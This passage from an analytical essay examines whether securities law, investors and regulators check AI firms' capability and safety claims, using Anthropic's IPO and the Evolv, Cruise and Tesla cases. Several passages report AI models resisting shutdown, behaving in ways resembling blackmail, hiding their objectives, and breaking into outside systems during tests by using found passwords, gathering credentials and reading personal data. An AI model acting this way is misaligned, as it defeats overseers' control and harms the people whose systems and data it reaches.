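The second change is that people who bought shares in a public offering can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration document, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove intent to deceive or, usually, that they read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors, the banks that sold the shares and the auditor can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully, which gives them a reason to question the company's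 claims beforehand. The last remaining claim in the 2022 suit against C3.ai rests on Section 11.

Forecasts also get less protection, because the safe harbor in the 1995 act does not apply to an initial public offering. This could matter for an AI developer whose value depends on what it expects to build. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve its own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. The safe harbor would cover such a forecast in an ordinary quarterly report, but in the S-1 Anthropic would have to rely on an older doctrine under which judges dismiss claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings. The S-1 is full of warnings, so the practical difference may be small.

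The law is strict about fault, but it limits a buyer's damages to the offer price minus what the shares were later worth. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $81.91 on November 24, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). Nobody had found a material falsehood in the prospectus by then. If somebody had, a buyer could have claimed at most $1.09 a share at that price, or about $1.2 billion for all 1.127 billion shares in the offering. Anthropic could have reduced this by showing that other news caused the fall. Somebody who paid $111.50 when trading opened would have had the same $1.09 claim, despite having lost nearly $30 a share.

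That buyer might have no claim under Section 11. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about Slack, that investors suing under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration document in question. Anthropic let directors, officers and staff other than the founders sell up to 315 million existing shares from the first day. If they all sold, more than a fifth of the tradable shares would have come from outside the offering, and somebody who bought on the Nasdaq would struggle to prove which kind they had. Courts have mostly refused to accept probabilities as proof. Investors who put $26 billion into a private placement alongside the offering have no Section 11 claim either, because their shares were not registered for public sale. Both groups would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove intent.

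AI companies make most of their capability claims in launch announcements, blog posts and interviews. Section 11, the strictest rule, doesn't cover these claims either, unless the company repeats them in the prospectus, the document that lawyers read most carefully.

### Few shares to trade

A company can be listed while most of its shares cannot yet be traded. Anthropic offered 980 million shares and the banks sold another 147 million, out of about 13.4 billion in total. The schedule below follows MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a column by the investor Michael Kramer. The totals show how many shares holders may sell, though many holders will choose not to.

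| Date | Newly sellable shares | Total | Approximate share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering | 1,127 million | 1,127 million | 8% |
| First trading day | 315 million | 1,442 million | 11% |
| December 15 | 303 million | 1,745 million | 13% |
| January 5 | 303 million | 2,048 million | 15% |
| January 19 | 353 million | 2,401 million | 18% |
| February 2 | 353 million | 2,754 million | 21% |
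| Two trading days after annual results | 1,700 million | 4,454 million | 33% |

More locked-up shares become available for sale after each set of results for the rest of the year. A lock-up weakens market discipline because the people who know most about the company cannot act on their doubts, and short sellers cannot borrow the shares those people hold.

In Edward Miller's example, 1,000 investors value a share at anywhere from $20 to $60, and with 250 shares for sale, the price is $50. If a lock-up holds back 150 of those shares, only the 100 most optimistic investors need to buy, and the price is $56. When the lock-up ends, the price falls back to $50, an 11% drop with no news. In practice, traders know the dates in advance, so some of the fall comes early. But if Anthropic's shares drop in mid-December, it will be hard to tell whether investors have learned something about Claude or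 the price is just adjusting to the sale of up to 303 million more shares.

Scarce shares also cost more to borrow. EquiLend, which tracks share lending, found that demand to borrow shares in both CoreWeave and the cryptocurrency firm Circle was high before the lock-up ended, and that the small supply made it harder to meet. CoreWeave listed in March 2025, and its shares then rose 287%. According to AllMind's *CoreWeave shares surge amid short sellers' pain*, short interest reached 32% of the float, the borrowing fee passed 150% a year, and short sellers had lost $1.6 billion on paper. At that fee, a short seller needs the price to fall by more than a tenth every month to break even.

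Anthropic's offering was far larger than CoreWeave's, so borrowing its shares may never get that expensive. Borrowing also depends on who bought the shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20% for ordinary individuals (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and brokers often can't lend out shares that individuals own outright. Index funds lend readily, but they buy whatever is in the index, whether or not the company's claims are true. The index provider MSCI added Anthropic at the end of November. One estimate is that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer (cited in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

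### The first days of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 34% above the offer price. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called the initial public offering the largest in history. The shares closed at $97.17 that day and $88.30 the next, and fell as low as $75.61 on November 24. Anyone who bought at the opening price and held until the close on November 24 had lost 27%.

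Press explanations for the fall in the share price included a wider sell-off, fears of a slowdown in building data centres, Apple's plans for its own AI agent and the coming supply of unlocked shares. None involved a false statement, so it would be a mistake to read the fall as a verdict on Anthropic's claims. The fund manager Peter Andersen told Reuters that the offering, like most, had probably been overpriced, and called the fall "the real price discovery".

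The size of the fall is hard to judge, even with an event study. On November 23 the Nasdaq 100 rose 5.8% and Anthropic's shares ended slightly lower, a loss of more than 6% relative to the index. But three days of trading are too few to estimate how closely the shares normally follow the market. Estimates of the company's value also differed. On the morning of November 24, FitzGerald (2026), in *The "Jensen Effect"*, put it at $601 billion, while Dina put it at about $1.5 trillion. The first figure seems to include only one class of shares, and the second appears to include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

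Many people were betting against the company by then. Before the listing, fund managers had prepared ten exchange-traded funds that multiply the daily movements of Anthropic's share price, half of them designed to gain when it falls. The Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas said he had never seen the bearish funds for a single share attract more interest than the bullish ones. These funds suit a bet of a day or two, but they are a poor way to bet that a capability claim will be discredited within a year. Because they reset daily, a fund that doubles the share's movements, whether bullish or bearish, loses 4% if the share rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next.

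Ordinary short selling was growing too, according to an Investing.com report, *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. The timing suggests that many of these traders were betting that the new supply of shares in December would lower the price. They could sensibly make that bet without any opinion about whether Claude does what Anthropic says.

SpaceX has a longer record but offers even less evidence. It raised $85.7 billion in June, and its shares took about a month to fall below the offer price, according to Dina. Facebook's shares fell below theirs on their second day of trading in 2012. This is common enough among large technology listings that it probably reflects how banks price them, and SpaceX's share price in particular is almost no evidence about xAI's models.

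### Owners who cannot be outvoted

A fall in the share price, even an informative one, disciplines a company only if it matters to the people in charge. At most listed companies, a low share price makes it more likely that shareholders will replace the directors or that a rival will buy the company. Anthropic's founders are largely safe from both. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that a special class of shares, Class F, lets them run the company indefinitely, and that they and employees together can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, an independent body with powers over the board, would take over only once enough founders had left.

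Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. In filings made while it was private, SpaceX put his share of the votes at nearly 80%, about twice his share of the equity. If it had then issued enough new shares to give outsiders a fifth of the votes, he would still have had more than 60%.

Founders still lose money when the share price falls. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each sold more than $280 million of shares in the offering, but a founder's remaining stake is usually worth much more than that. The company's need for capital may be the stronger pressure. Anthropic had $131 billion before the listing and raised most of another $119.5 billion in the offering and the private placement, so it can ignore its share price for some time. But that adds up to about $250 billion, against $800 billion of computing commitments. Revenue or investors will have to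 cover the rest, and investors who feel deceived will ask for a lower price.

Courts could also become less of a threat if newly listed companies adopt arbitration clauses, which the SEC tolerates, where the law of their home state allows them. Arbitration rules out most group suits and is mostly private. Other companies could learn from the rulings on GigaCloud and Cruise how far they could stretch a phrase such as "the human out of the loop", but usually only the two sides would know what an arbitrator decided.

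## Can markets discipline claims about safety?

Investors pay for what they expect a company to earn, so they have a reason to correct a lab that overstates its revenue or its models' abilities. But a false safety claim may barely change expected earnings, even when it hides a serious danger.

### Why a false safety claim can leave the price alone

Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system can fall on people who own no shares in the company. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so they would lose at most $500 billion, and everyone else would bear the other $1.5 trillion. The expected loss each year is $5 billion for shareholders and $15 billion for everyone else.

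Now suppose the developer persuades investors that the chance is only 0.5%. The investors then overlook an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year, or 0.5% of the company's value. A short seller who knew the true figure but couldn't convince anyone else would expect to gain only half a percentage point a year, and an ordinary fee for borrowing the shares could cancel that gain.

An insurer that had to pay for damage caused by an AI system would have a stronger reason to check the developer's safety claims. But Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

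Investors also learn little about the risk of rare disasters from a developer's track record. A developer with a 1% chance of an accident each year has a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years (0.99¹⁰), and a developer with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance. Ten years without an accident therefore provide almost no evidence about which developer is safer, and a trader who bet on an accident at the riskier one would have paid fees for a decade and probably lost the bet.

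Many safety claims are promises, which a company can break or rewrite without having stated a falsehood. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. It published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it five times by April 2026. An investor who felt misled by a change would have to show that Anthropic never intended to follow the earlier version, or that it misdescribed its practices at the time.

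Cautious wording also protects companies. A judge in California dismissed a suit over the AI features of GitLab, which makes software development tools, partly because its managers kept saying "we believe", "we think" and "we feel" (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, 2026). Labs can easily phrase their safety judgements the same way, and often have good reason to, because the science is uncertain.

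### Do share prices include AI risk?

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looks for a risk premium, the extra average return that investors demand for holding shares that do badly at bad times. In theory, a risk can earn a premium only if it hits many companies at once, because investors can protect themselves from harm to any one company by owning many.

From 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published from 2016 to 2025, Shen selected the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term. A program grouped words that tend to appear together into 18 topics and treated each article as a mixture of those topics. Shen read the 20 most typical articles for each topic, with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol as a second reviewer, and dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk.

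The next step was to match the remaining 14 topics to the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks, by comparing each topic's main words with the catalogue's definitions. One topic, about elections, government policy and online platforms, was assigned 36% to misinformation and the rest to two other domains. An article half about this topic would therefore add 0.18 (0.5 × 0.36) to that day's misinformation score.

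Shen then predicted each day's score from the previous day's and treated the difference between the actual and predicted scores as a surprise. For every listed American company, Shen estimated how strongly its shares had moved with these surprises over the previous three months. Shen then sorted the companies into five groups by that sensitivity and compared the groups' returns over the following month.

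| Risk domain | Topics that fed the score | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 0 | Not tested |
| Privacy and security | 4 | None found |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0.49% to 0.57% a month |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 5 | None found |
| Human–computer interaction | 0 | Not tested |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | None found |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 0 | Not tested |

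The misinformation premium is about 6% or 7% a year after adjusting for the market and other known influences on returns. It was statistically significant in all 30 versions of Shen's main regression and also appeared in the years before ChatGPT.

However, the misinformation label is misleading, because the score peaked when the newspaper covered government policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and technology firms' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that investors wanted compensation for uncertainty about AI regulation. The premium is therefore weak evidence of whether investors penalize companies that spread falsehoods.

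The evidence for the premium is also weaker than the regressions suggest. Before the adjustments, the gap in returns between the most and least sensitive shares was 0.43% a month, which chance could explain. The gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups also shrank, from 0.0915 when Shen formed them to 0.0044, about 5% as large, in the month when Shen measured their returns.

Shen could not test AI system failures, the domain that matters most for safety claims, because none of the 14 topics matched it closely enough. The sample included articles about human extinction, but they did not form a topic that the program linked to this domain. Shen had expected no premium there, reasoning that most technical failures still affect particular systems and their users. Even a premium would not show that investors catch false safety claims, because it measures the extra return they demand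 for a risk they know about. Individual companies whose safety claims were discredited offer a more direct test.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools and stadiums. It went public in July 2021 by merging with a SPAC, and it told customers and investors that its system could find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. Outsiders can test this kind of claim fairly easily, since anyone with access to a scanner can carry a knife through it.

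According to a notice from the law firm Glancy Prongay & Murray, the trade publication IPVM reported in November 2022 that Evolv had colluded with a publicly funded sports security centre to hide test results showing that its scanners missed weapons. Investors sued in March 2024, alleging that Evolv had materially overstated how well its products worked, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

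The largest documented fall in Evolv's share price followed news about its accounting rather than its scanners' effectiveness. In October 2024 the company disclosed that some sales contracts had contained extra conditions that its accountants did not know about. The shares dropped by around 40%, according to *Evolv Tech Settled With Investors Over Financial Reporting Failures*, 11thestate's guide for investors claiming money from the settlement. The investors' suit came to cover both problems. Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* describes allegations that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' effectiveness and booked millions in revenue from unpaid trials.

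Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle investors' claims. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that the investors estimated this at about 9% of the most they could have won, which implies a maximum of roughly $167 million. They told the court this was more than twice the usual share for cases of that size. A judge gave the deal preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for September 24, according to Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. Shareholders also sued on the company's behalf, and Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* set out terms for ending those cases.

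The settlement is a good result for investors by the standards of AI suits, but it doesn't separate the safety claim from the accounting. If Evolv's accounting had been sound, investors would have had to rely on the scanners' failures alone and on a smaller fall in the share price.

Pupils at a school with a faulty scanner have no part in the settlement unless their families owned shares. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, came closer to helping them. It accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners and announced a proposed order that would ban unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI. The order would also let certain schools cancel contracts that normally tied them in for several years.

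### Cruise's driverless cars

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. GM, which owned most of Cruise, had said the cars were already safer than human drivers.

Investors alleged that Cruise's senior executives learned about the dragging within hours, but showed incomplete video and told the press that the car had stopped on impact. FindLaw's text of the March 2025 ruling, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, recounts these allegations and the three announcements that revealed the truth. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, Cruise stopped all its driverless cars on October 26, and investors learned of a recall on November 8. GM's shares allegedly fell by about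 2.3%, 4.8% and a little over 3% in response, about 10% in total.

The shares had already dropped 3.36% on October 3, the day after local television reported the crash, according to Rosen Law Firm's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2023), an earlier version of the suit. The later complaint left this fall out of its list of corrective disclosures, perhaps because the first reports revealed the accident but not that Cruise had misdescribed it. Rosen's complaint also attributed a 2.35% fall on October 5 to news about GM's airbags, so an unrelated safety problem was lowering the price in the same weeks.

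A 10% fall is large for a company of GM's size but small relative to Cruise's supposed value. Investors valued Cruise at about $30 billion in early 2021, more than half of GM's market value. If traders had still believed that figure and then given up on Cruise, GM's shares should have lost around half their value. Traders may never have believed the valuation, or may have expected Cruise to recover. Either way, GM's share price depended much less on the safety claim than the company's own story implied.

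The regulator that set off the first of those three falls could take away the permits Cruise needed to earn revenue, and it said publicly that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Investors therefore learned from one announcement that the claim was unreliable and would cost GM money.

The lawsuit has done less. The court rejected the claim over "safer than a human driver" but let one over "Level 4" autonomy, a grade in an engineering standard, proceed against Cruise and two of its executives. Pao and colleagues think the second claim survived because the judge could not yet tell whether the cars met the standard. By that logic, a lab that reports meeting a named safety standard takes a greater legal risk than one that just calls its model safe.

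In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers. The investors had conceded that each defendant was liable only for its own statements, and the surviving statements about Cruise's readiness for business had not come from GM, according to GM's law firm in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) attributes those statements to a former chief of Cruise. A parent company can therefore gain from a subsidiary's claims and still escape the suit over them, although GM's shareholders had already lost money when the share price fell. The case against Cruise continued, and in May 2026 the investors asked to sue as a group, according to Kim's *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (2026).

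Cruise also entered a deferred prosecution agreement with prosecutors, under which the government drops charges if the company meets certain conditions. GM and Cruise argued that the agreement was irrelevant to the investors' suit, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Investors sued Tesla over statements from 2019 to 2023 about how safe its driver-assistance software was, what it could do and when it would drive by itself. The case did not centre on a single crash or announcement. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises* (2024) summarizes their complaint that Elon Musk, the chief executive, had promised technology safer than a human driver when it was "plagued with safety issues".

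The investors lost at every stage. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Musk had claimed only that a driver using the software was safer than a driver without it, not that the software drove more safely than people. Data on how often drivers had to intervene did not show that this narrower claim was false.

This reading makes the claim very hard for an outsider to test. Disproving it would require comparing crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads with and without the software, and Tesla holds much of the data. The investors could have obtained internal records only if their case survived the motion to dismiss, but they needed those records for it to survive.

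Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned, and the judges thought this made an intent to deceive less likely. Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* reports that the investors alleged Musk sold $39 billion of shares before the truth emerged. The appeals judges found that he had sold after the disclosures and had an innocent reason, since he needed cash to buy Twitter. They never decided whether the disclosures had lowered the share price. Mealey's' *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026.

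| Company | Safety claim | Event | Share price | Court result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Scanners find weapons and ignore harmless items | Report of hidden test failures, 2022; accounting disclosure, 2024 | About −40% after the accounting disclosure | $15 million settlement, preliminary approval April 2026 |
| GM (Cruise) | Cars safer than a human driver | Pedestrian dragged, October 2023; permits suspended | About −10% over three announcements (alleged) | GM dismissed February 2026; case against Cruise continues |
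| Tesla | Drivers safer with the software than without it | None that a court accepted as revealing a falsehood | Fall alleged; appeals court did not examine it | Dismissed 2024, upheld December 2025 |

The market reacted most clearly when a safety problem threatened permits or sales, or coincided with bad accounts. Frontier labs face less of this pressure because no agency issues permits for language models as California does for driverless cars.

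### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's S-1 is the most detailed safety disclosure any AI lab has made to investors. The filing is 335 pages long (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist shutdown. Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan adds that, according to the filing, the models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may reduce Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment.

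Anthropic was less definite about its commitments. It acknowledged that its success depends on building the best models and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays the danger down considerably. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, all to look like a normal company. Chakravorti points out that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and argues that it would suit Anthropic because a public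 benefit corporation already has to report on how it serves the people its conduct affects.

The length of the risk section is poor evidence either way. Lawyers write risk factors to protect the company, and Tesla's warnings show how well they can do that. Anthropic lists its own candour as a risk because opponents might use its public statements against it in court.

Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in the offering despite the warnings, according to DMNews, but this doesn't show that they dismissed the danger. Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for years, so the S-1 contained little that should have changed the price. Extinction would also make cash, government bonds and supermarket shares as worthless as Anthropic's shares. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who agreed would have a reason to save less, but no reason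 to hold a supermarket's shares instead of Anthropic's.

### Do labs overstate the danger?

Critics also make the opposite charge, that labs talk up danger because a frightening product sounds powerful. An essay on the website The State of AI argues that for five years, warnings about extinction had almost no downside for Anthropic and set it apart from rivals as the responsible lab. It adds that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it says there.

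The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that today's systems justify the alarm. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. He points out that millions of software developers use such agents every day without worrying that they will go rogue.

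Some evidence suggests the warnings are not only advertising. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A person leaving the industry has little reason to advertise it. Sincere beliefs can still be wrong, and a company can profit from a warning it believes.

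Newport and Mowshowitz are partly talking about different things, since Newport is discussing current agents and Mowshowitz is worried about what Anthropic plans to build. A share price couldn't settle their disagreement. If a lab exaggerates danger and investors take this as a sign of ability, the price rises, and it falls back only if the models disappoint. Investors would then sell because the models were less capable than they expected, and might never consider whether the warning was false. An investor who sued over the warning would also have to prove that a forecast about the distant future was false when the company made it.

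### When models broke into real systems

The safety incidents of summer 2026 should have been a good test of market discipline, because several labs had to disclose specific failures within weeks of one another. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

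Anthropic made these disclosures between late July and early September, before its shares began trading in November. Buyers could already read about the incidents in the prospectus, so no fall in the share price can be traced to them. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If that statement was materially false, people who bought in the offering could sue under Section 11 without proving intent. The statement is narrower than it may sound, because Anthropic had already judged the behaviour misaligned and the models reckless in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

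Meta and Google were publicly traded throughout. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three. It is unclear whether either disclosure moved the company's share price, and a modest fall would be nearly impossible to detect. If an incident costs a $3 trillion company $5 billion in lost business and legal bills, its shares should fall by 0.17%. But if the shares typically move 1.5% a day for other reasons, a researcher would need about 320 similar incidents to be reasonably sure of the effect. Several labs also had the same problem, so a customer worried about one had few obviously safer alternatives.

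OpenAI's decision that September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had fallen short in alignment tests, had no share price to move.

### Checks that do not need a share price

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it. A company can rewrite its framework but must publish and justify the change. These rules give a voluntary policy like Anthropic's some legal weight.

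The law fills several gaps left by investor suits. It covers private companies such as OpenAI, and it doesn't require proof that anyone bought shares, relied on the statement or lost money. It also seems to cover labs that exaggerate danger, not only those that hide it. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic reportedly earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

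The FTC can obtain a company's internal records before it accuses anyone, while investors normally have to persuade a judge first. In October 2026, according to CBS News, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas are not evidence that either company said anything false.

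The FTC's approach to proof suits safety claims better than the one used in investor lawsuits. In the Evolv case, the FTC said that companies must be able to back up what they say about their technology. Tesla's investors lost because they could not show that a safety statement was false. Under the FTC's approach, a company that had never collected evidence for its safety claims would be at fault for that reason.

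Outside evaluators could give investors, the FTC and California's attorney general evidence to act on. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to publish reports on catastrophic risk online, with some redactions, and aims to have credible independent reviewers examine them. An investor could use such a review much as a lender uses an audit, especially if the reviewers ran the same tests on every lab and published the results on a fixed schedule.

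Auditors are liable to investors for the accounts they approve in a prospectus, but evaluators of AI models usually carry no such liability and depend on the developer for access. IPVM's account of Evolv shows the danger of this, because the sports security centre that was supposed to test the company's scanners independently allegedly helped to hide their failures.

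## Do companies change what they say after being caught?

Wong and Zhao found in *Post-apocalyptic* that companies' investment fell by 7.2% on average after activist short sellers attacked them, while their financing fell by 24.5% and their payouts to shareholders by 7.6%.

Short sellers look for companies in trouble, so these falls might have happened anyway. Wong and Zhao tested this and concluded that the activists' skill at picking declining companies was unlikely to explain the falls. They also found that companies more vulnerable to "short and distort" schemes cut back more. A false report contains no real news about a company's prospects, so this suggests the attack itself causes some of the decline. But companies that are more vulnerable to these schemes may also have been less stable already.

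Wong and Zhao traced the cuts in investment to a higher cost of capital, closer monitoring and feedback from the share price. To raise $100 million, a company has to sell 2 million new shares at $50 but almost 2.9 million at $35, so its existing owners give up more of the business. Closer monitoring makes wasteful projects harder to defend, and managers may take the lower price as a judgement on their plans and drop some of them. The average target also became more efficient, so some of the lost investment was probably not worth making.

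Changes in investment and efficiency don't measure honesty. Suppose a company has told investors that it is building its own AI. After a short seller's report, it cuts its AI team from 50 people to 40 and keeps the same investor slides. Its investment has fallen and its efficiency may have improved, but its claim is now further from the truth.

### Replies to short reports

Most targets say nothing. In the 351 cases that Brendel and Ryans studied, companies replied within two weeks only 31% of the time. They denied the allegations after 28% of the reports, published additional information after 12%, sued the short seller or threatened to after 6%, and hired outside lawyers to investigate after 4%. (Some did more than one of these.)

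No company in the sample simply admitted that the report was right. Brendel and Ryans knew of one outside their American sample that had. In July 2014 the short seller Gotham City Research accused the Spanish Wi-Fi provider Let's Gowex of fraud. The chief executive confessed, and the company went bankrupt.

A guilty company has reasons to keep quiet. Investors only partly believe a short seller's report, so a confession would lower the share price further. A reply also draws attention to the report, and a false reply creates new legal liability. This risk matters less to managers already committing fraud, since one more false statement adds little to their liability.

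Companies are more likely to respond when their share price falls sharply. They replied to 52% of the reports in the quarter with the worst initial returns, and to only 24% of the rest. But a denial is weak evidence about guilt. About 3% of the companies that denied the allegations later faced an SEC accounting case, compared with 7% of those that stayed silent, and that 3% is only about three companies.

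An internal investigation is the response most likely to lead to a correction, and companies seem to order one mainly when the evidence against them is strong. Shares of the 14 companies that ordered one had fallen by an average of 24% in the three days around the short seller's report. According to BusinessThink's *Responding to activist short seller attacks*, three investigations cleared the company and six confirmed wrongdoing. The other five companies published no results and later left their exchanges. Lawyers' findings are confidential unless the company releases them, so a board can learn the results without telling investors.

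A company may have to restate revenue it misreported, but it can drop an exaggerated capability claim from its next presentation without saying the claim was wrong.

### AI talk since the first SEC cases

More S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on their earnings calls after the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. FactSet, a financial data firm, found the term "AI" in 212 companies' calls for the first quarter of 2024 and in 241 for the fourth. Two years after the first count, the number had risen 59% to 337, the highest in ten years and 68% of all calls (Butters, 2026, *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*).

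These counts measure how many companies mention AI, not whether their claims are accurate. A bank that warns about AI-assisted fraud counts the same as one that boasts about its chatbot. Li's data suit the question better because they compare talk with hiring, but they stop in mid-2024, about three months after the first cases. A proper test would score the claims of companies in the same industry as Presto Automation, the drive-through firm, before and after its January 2025 settlement, and compare the change with the change in other industries.

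Delphia, one of the two advisers in the March 2024 cases, shows how little a private warning can achieve. During an SEC examination in 2021, the firm acknowledged that it had not built the AI it advertised or used its clients' data as it had described. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Advisers for Alleged False and Misleading Statements*, it took some steps to fix the problem but allegedly kept making similar claims in advertisements until August 2023. The alleged claims therefore continued for about two years after the examination, until the firm faced the threat of a public case and a fine.

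Formal filings show some signs of caution. In *SEC’s AI Stance Holds Steady Under New Leadership*, Intelligize judged that the SEC's warnings were starting to work, noting that the lender Upstart had mentioned the agency's AI-washing cases in its annual report. Morrison (2026), in *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings*, describes a later Intelligize report that found more warnings about AI-related legal risks in recent annual reports.

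A company can warn investors about enforcement without making its claims more careful. Upstart had good reason to mention the risk, because investors had been suing it since 2022 over how it described its lending model. It could do so without changing that description. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025) drew on more than 7,800 corporate filings. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026), about two thirds of the AI disclosures stressed benefits and left out significant risks such as service outages.

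Strauss and colleagues are more hopeful about enforcement itself, and argue that companies' disclosures about cryptocurrency and cybersecurity improved after real prosecutions. Short sellers' conduct supports this, since Muddy Waters rewrote its disclaimer after prosecutors charged Andrew Left. However, that change was easy to make because the firm only had to add two words and lost no customers.

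### Saying less instead

Environmental claims are the nearest comparison, because campaigners and regulators have been challenging them for longer than they have challenged AI claims. The comparison is imperfect because emissions are easier to measure than the quality of an AI system.

*The Value of NGO Activism* finds that share prices fell when campaign groups accused companies of misleading environmental or social claims, especially when the issue mattered to the company's finances. Companies that the groups had criticized over climate claims then reduced their direct emissions, although there was an offsetting effect. The AI equivalent would be a company hiring the engineers it had boasted about, which would close the gap between claim and reality without changing the claim. Stricter law can also reduce misleading claims. Greenwashing among China's listed companies fell after the country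 introduced a new environmental protection law.

Other companies respond by talking less, a practice known as greenhushing. In a student thesis on the European Union's proposed Green Claims Directive, Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) found that companies that greenwashed tended to cut some of their environmental communication, and that the pattern differed between messages to investors and those to consumers. This correlation does not show that fear of the rules caused the cuts.

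Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, looked for the same choice in AI. Each year, Ju ranked companies against their peers and sorted them into ten groups by how much they said about their past AI investment, and separately into ten groups by their share of AI-skilled staff. A company in group 9 for talk and group 3 for staff scores +6, which indicates AI washing. A company with those groups reversed scores −6, which Ju calls AI hushing.

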